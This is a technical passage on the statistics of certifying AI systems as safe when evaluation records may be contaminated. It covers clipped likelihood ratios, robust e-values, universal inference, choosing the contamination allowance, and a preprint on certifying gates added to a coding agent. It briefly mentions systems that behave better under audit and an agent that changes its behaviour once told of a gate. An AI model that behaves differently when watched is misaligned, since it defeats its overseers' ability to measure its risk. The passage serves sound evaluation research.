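The longer test also refuses more safe systems. A system with a recorded failure rate of 0.1% passes all 598 trials 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter test's 299. If errors can also turn passes into failures, even a perfect system could have the same recorded failure rate as an unsafe one, such as 0.5%. Huber's theory therefore requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than half the total variation distance between the assumed safe and unsafe distributions. Without this condition, the test keeps its level, but no test can have useful power against every distribution near the safe one.

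### Clipping the likelihood ratio

For scores, an allowance changes the test itself. Let $r(x)=p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ be the ordinary likelihood ratio for one score, with the assumed safe density on top and the unsafe one below. Huber replaced it with a clipped ratio,

$$\max\{c',\min\{c'',\,r(x)\}\},$$

so that no single score can count for more than $c''$ or less than $c'$. The upper limit solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\Big\{P_0[r<c'']+\tfrac{1}{c''}P_1[r\ge c'']\Big\}=1,$$

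and a matching equation gives the lower one.

These limits come from the least favourable pair, the two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart. The clipped ratio is the likelihood ratio of that pair. Huber proved that no distribution in the unsafe neighbourhood makes false certification more likely than the pair's unsafe member does, so bounding the probability of false certification for that member bounds it for the whole neighbourhood.

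In the earlier example, low scores are good, a safe system has scores from $N(0,1)$, and an unsafe system at the limit has scores from $N(1,1)$. With an allowance of 1%, $c''$ is about 4.85 and $c'$ about 0.21. Suppose the system is exactly at the limit, but a fault records one score in 100 as −100. Each such score multiplies the ordinary ratio by about $e^{100}$, so the ordinary test is certain to certify the unsafe system. In the clipped test, each faulty score multiplies the ratio by less than five, no more than low scores from a safe system routinely do (worked example).

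### Robust e-values

Huber's test makes the best possible trade between the two errors, but he did not explain how to set its thresholds for a chosen level such as 5%. Saha and Ramdas solve this by dividing the clipped ratio by the largest expected value it can have under the contaminated null. If $s(x)$ is the clipped ratio, the factor for one score is

$$E_\varepsilon(x)=\frac{s(x)}{E_{P_0}[s(X)]+(c''-c')\,\varepsilon}.$$

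The second term in the denominator accounts for the contamination. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability can raise the average of a quantity that lies between $c'$ and $c''$ by at most $(c''-c')\varepsilon$. The expected factor is therefore at most 1 for every distribution in the neighbourhood. This makes the running product an e-process, so the tester can certify whenever the product reaches 20.

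The 5% level holds even if an adversary chooses the contamination of each score after seeing all the earlier ones. This extends the condition Singh found for the sequential test. For pass-or-fail results, the chance of a recorded failure on each trial, given the past, must now stay above $p_0-\varepsilon$ instead of $p_0$. The looser condition helps with small drifts but not with clustered failures.

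A null hypothesis usually contains many distributions. Saha and Ramdas therefore build the clipped ratio from the unsafe distribution closest to the safe one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and replace $E_{P_0}[s(X)]$ with its largest value over the whole null. In simple cases, the closest distribution also gives that largest value. For example, if every mean of 1 or more is unsafe and the safe mean is 0, the tester can use $N(1,1)$ for all the unsafe means. If she does not know how a safe system's scores are distributed, she can estimate the distribution from earlier scores with a method that resists outliers, such as the median. A poor estimate reduces the test's power but does not make the test invalid.

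A small allowance slows the test modestly. In the normal example, the log of the ordinary ratio grows by an average of 0.50 per score for a safe system. With a 1% allowance, the log of the robust ratio grows by an average of 0.43 if the scores are clean and 0.40 under the worst contamination. The ratio then takes seven or eight scores on average to reach 20, instead of six, ignoring overshoot (worked example). Saha and Ramdas prove that the growth rate tends to the best possible uncontaminated rate as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

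### When the outliers are the failures

Clipping limits the effect of extreme scores that are mistakes, but in a safety test it may also limit the effect of real failures, which can produce extreme scores on the bad side.

In the earlier example, 99.5% of the system's scores come from $N(0,1)$ and 0.5% from $N(6,1)$, and a score above 4 is a failure. The system's true risk is 0.49%, more than three times the limit implied by $N(1,1)$, but its distribution is within 0.5% of the safe model and about 38% away from the unsafe one. A robust test with a 1% allowance therefore treats it as a safe system with a few corrupted scores and is certain to certify it. The ordinary test also certifies this system wrongly, but clipping makes the problem worse because a score of 6 divides the ordinary ratio by about 245 and the clipped ratio by only about five. The ordinary test is certain to certify such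 systems only when less than 8% of scores come from $N(6,1)$, while the clipped test is certain to certify them up to about 21% (worked example).

The theorem is not at fault, since it promises control only near the assumed unsafe distribution. For certification, the tester has to define the unsafe set by actual risk. If the true distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of some distribution $P_\theta$ in the model, then

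$$\text{true risk}\;\le\;P_\theta(\text{failure})+\varepsilon .$$

She can therefore certify if her test shows that the modelled risk is below $p_0-\varepsilon$. The allowance must again be smaller than the limit. With a limit of one in a billion, as in Levy and Perl's braking example, she would have to know that the normal curve is accurate to better than one part in a billion.

### Universal inference

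Wasserman and colleagues introduced universal inference in 2020 for models too irregular for the usual large-sample theory. A tester can use it for certification as follows:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. Use the first half to choose any estimate $\hat P$ of the distribution.
3. On the second half, compare the likelihood of every distribution in the model with that of $\hat P$. Discard any distribution whose likelihood is less than a twentieth of $\hat P$'s.
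4. Certify if no unsafe distribution is left.

The procedure is also called the split likelihood ratio test. Once $\hat P$ has been chosen using the first half of the data, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true distribution on the second half has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time, so a tester who rejects distributions above that threshold rarely rejects the true one. This guarantee holds at every sample size, but the tester can keep the true distribution only if the model contains it.

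Park and colleagues show that universal inference can fail even in a simple case. Their model contains only two Bernoulli distributions, with success probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and the true probability is barely above 1/2. The 3/4 distribution is closer to the truth, but universal inference rejects it far more than 5% of the time.

Suppose the tester's model allows only two failure rates, 1/4 and 3/4. The limit is 50%, the true rate is 50.01%, and each half of the data has 1,000 trials. The first half favours the safe rate of 1/4 about half the time. In the second half, each pass triples the likelihood ratio in favour of 1/4 and each failure divides it by three, so 502 passes and 498 failures give a ratio of 81. The test certifies this unsafe system about 23% of the time. The tester treats a tiny imbalance as strong evidence because such balanced results would almost never occur under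 either rate in her model.

When the model is correct, universal inference is usually too conservative. Suppose scores are normal with a known standard deviation and the tester splits them evenly. A system exactly at the limit gets a certificate about 0.05% of the time instead of 5%, and the test needs about four times as many scores as the ordinary one for 80% power (worked example). *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (Takatsu, 2025) shows that the coverage of a nominal 95% set can tend to 100% as data accumulate, including under a wrong model. Takatsu's remedy divides the statistic by its estimated standard deviation and corrects its bias. This restores 95% coverage only in large samples, so it gives up the exact guarantee that made the method attractive.

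### The closest model is not the true risk

Park and colleagues' robust version changes step 3 so that the tester discards a distribution $P$ in the model only if the data show that $P$ is further from the truth than $\hat P$ is. The closest distribution in the model is never further away than $\hat P$, so a valid test of relative fit keeps it at least 95% of the time, even when the model is wrong. With the rates of 1/4 and 3/4, the tester checks whether the failure rate is significantly below one half, and would then need 473 or fewer failures in the second half, instead of 498 (worked example). The guarantee is exact or approximate, depending on the measure of distance and the test.

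She also has to choose how to measure distance. The pseudo-true parameter uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can behave oddly when failures are rare. Park and colleagues consider a model with only two failure rates, zero and one half. If the true rate is one in a million, the closer rate by Kullback–Leibler divergence is one half, because a rate of zero makes any failure impossible. The closer rate by total variation distance is zero.

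Neither answer is the true risk, which limits the method's use for certification. The method gives a valid statement about the best approximation within the model, but that approximation may be safe when the system is not. Using a more stable distance can make the risk estimate worse. In the example with two kinds of score, the closest normal curve by Kullback–Leibler divergence implies a risk of 0.00013, against a true risk of 0.0049. Distances that resist outliers bring the curve back towards $N(0,1)$, which describes most of the scores better but does not account for the failures, and implies a risk of about 0.00003 (worked example).

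The true risk exceeds the modelled risk by at most the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions. But to use this bound, the tester has to know that distance, which is the same as knowing the allowance for model error.

### Choosing the allowance

An evaluator cannot determine the allowance for model error from the scores. She would need about $3/\varepsilon$ trials to rule out a group of bad scores that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the total. Since $\varepsilon$ must be below the failure-rate limit, that is more trials than the zero-failure test requires.

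Checking the log by hand has a similar problem. A tester can show that fewer than 0.5% of outcomes are misrecorded by rechecking 598 random trials and finding no mistakes. But if all 598 were genuine passes, she already has more than the 299 needed to certify the system at 1%. The allowance saves work only if the evidence for it comes from elsewhere, such as earlier checks of the same log on other systems. She then has to assume that the log is as reliable now as it was in those checks.

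An allowance could also cover a system that behaves better under audit, if someone could put an upper bound on the improvement. If the maximum acceptable failure rate is 5% and auditing lowers a system's failure rate by at most 60%, as in deVadoss's hypothetical system, an unsafe system fails at least 2% of audit trials. An allowance of 3 percentage points is then enough, and the zero-failure test takes 149 trials instead of 59 (worked example), but no audit result can establish the 60% figure.

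Setting the allowance slightly too low has a limited effect in a short test. If the tester allows for 0.4 percentage points of hidden failures when the true figure is 0.5, she runs 498 clean trials instead of 598, and her false certification rate at the 1% limit is 8%. In a longer test that permits some failures, the shortfall acts like any other fixed bias, and the false certification rate approaches 100% as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 trials, it is about 37% (worked example).

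Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a clipped likelihood ratio test can break down even when the shortfall is a vanishing fraction of the allowance. They construct two distributions over three possible results:

| Result | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\tfrac12-10\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| 2 | $\tfrac12+8\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| 3 | $2\varepsilon$ | 0 |

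Suppose the first describes a safe system and the second an unsafe one. Only the safe system produces result 3, so that result is by far the strongest evidence of safety. Contamination of exactly $\varepsilon$ can make result 3 equally common in both systems, so that it no longer helps tell them apart. A test calibrated to slightly less contamination still counts it as evidence of safety. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the probability that this test certifies the contaminated unsafe system tends to 1 as data accumulate. If the adversary can only delete records, the test instead fails to certify the safe system.

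Suppose the true contamination is one in a million and the tester's allowance is 10% too small. With a billion observations, she would calculate a false certification rate of about 0.06%, but the actual rate is about 53%. The actual rate reaches 95% at roughly 370 billion observations (worked example). The example is extreme because the two systems differ by only one part in 100,000, and the theorem does not imply that every clipped test is this fragile. It does imply that a nearly correct allowance does not guarantee a nearly correct error rate.

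A generous allowance avoids this danger but can require much more data. In the same example, a tester who allows for one in a million when the true figure is 10% lower needs more than a hundred times as many observations as someone who knows the exact figure (worked example). Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that if the allowance is at most a quarter of the total variation distance between the hypotheses, raising it by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$ changes the required sample by at most a constant factor. A slightly larger allowance also covers an adversary who sees the whole dataset before altering it, and requires a similar amount of data.

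### The tolerance for changes to an agent

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) calculates how much model error an organisation can tolerate when deciding whether to change an AI agent that it already runs. The change might be a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again. The organisation's logs, recorded without the gate, show the outcome of episodes in which the gate would never have acted, but not what the agent would do after a refusal. The organisation therefore restores saved copies of the agent's working environment and reruns only the remaining episodes.

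Let $q_0$ be the share of all episodes that the log already shows to be harmful under the new rule, $m$ the share it leaves unsettled, and $p$ the rate of harm among those. The changed agent's risk is $q=q_0+mp$. A rerun may not behave exactly like live operation, so let $\gamma$ be the largest total variation distance between the two. Zhao and colleagues prove that if

$$m\gamma\;\ge\;p_0-q,$$

no test based on the reruns can certify the safe change more often than it might certify an unsafe one. A test with a level of 5% would then have at most 5% power, however many episodes it reran. The left side is the most that errors in the reruns can distort the total risk, and the right side is the system's margin of safety. The same reasoning applies to the misrecorded trials. With a limit of 1% and an allowance of 0.5 percentage points, no valid test can reliably certify a system whose true rate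 is 0.5%, even if the log happens to be perfect.

The researchers tried the method on a coding agent in a sandbox, with 7,200 logged episodes and a harm limit of 25%. From the log alone, they could only bound the rate of harm for one gate between 10.0% and 45.1%. They estimated the rate at 15.8% from reruns and 16.5% from a live trial. For a second gate, the corresponding estimates were 27.9% and 28.8%. The first gate passed and the second failed in both the reruns and the live trials.

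If the first gate's true risk equals its rerun estimate, the margin is 9.2 percentage points and 35.1% of episodes are unsettled, so certification becomes impossible once $\gamma$ reaches 26%. The number of reruns needed rises well before that. In theory, a test with a 5% level and 80% power needs an average of at least about 12 reruns if they are perfect, 160 if $\gamma$ may be 20%, and 3,700 if it may be 25%. If the risk limit were 17% instead of 25%, certification would become impossible once $\gamma$ reached about 3.4% (worked example).

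These results assume that episodes are independent and that the agent doesn't know about the change. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the gate cut short more episodes than expected from the logs. The experiments used models from only one family. In all four comparisons, live harm was higher than predicted from the reruns, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Close agreement between the averages doesn't show that $\gamma$ is small, because errors in different episodes can cancel out. The organisation therefore has to declare an allowance before it sees the results, add it to the upper bound from the reruns, and approve the change only if the total is within the limit.
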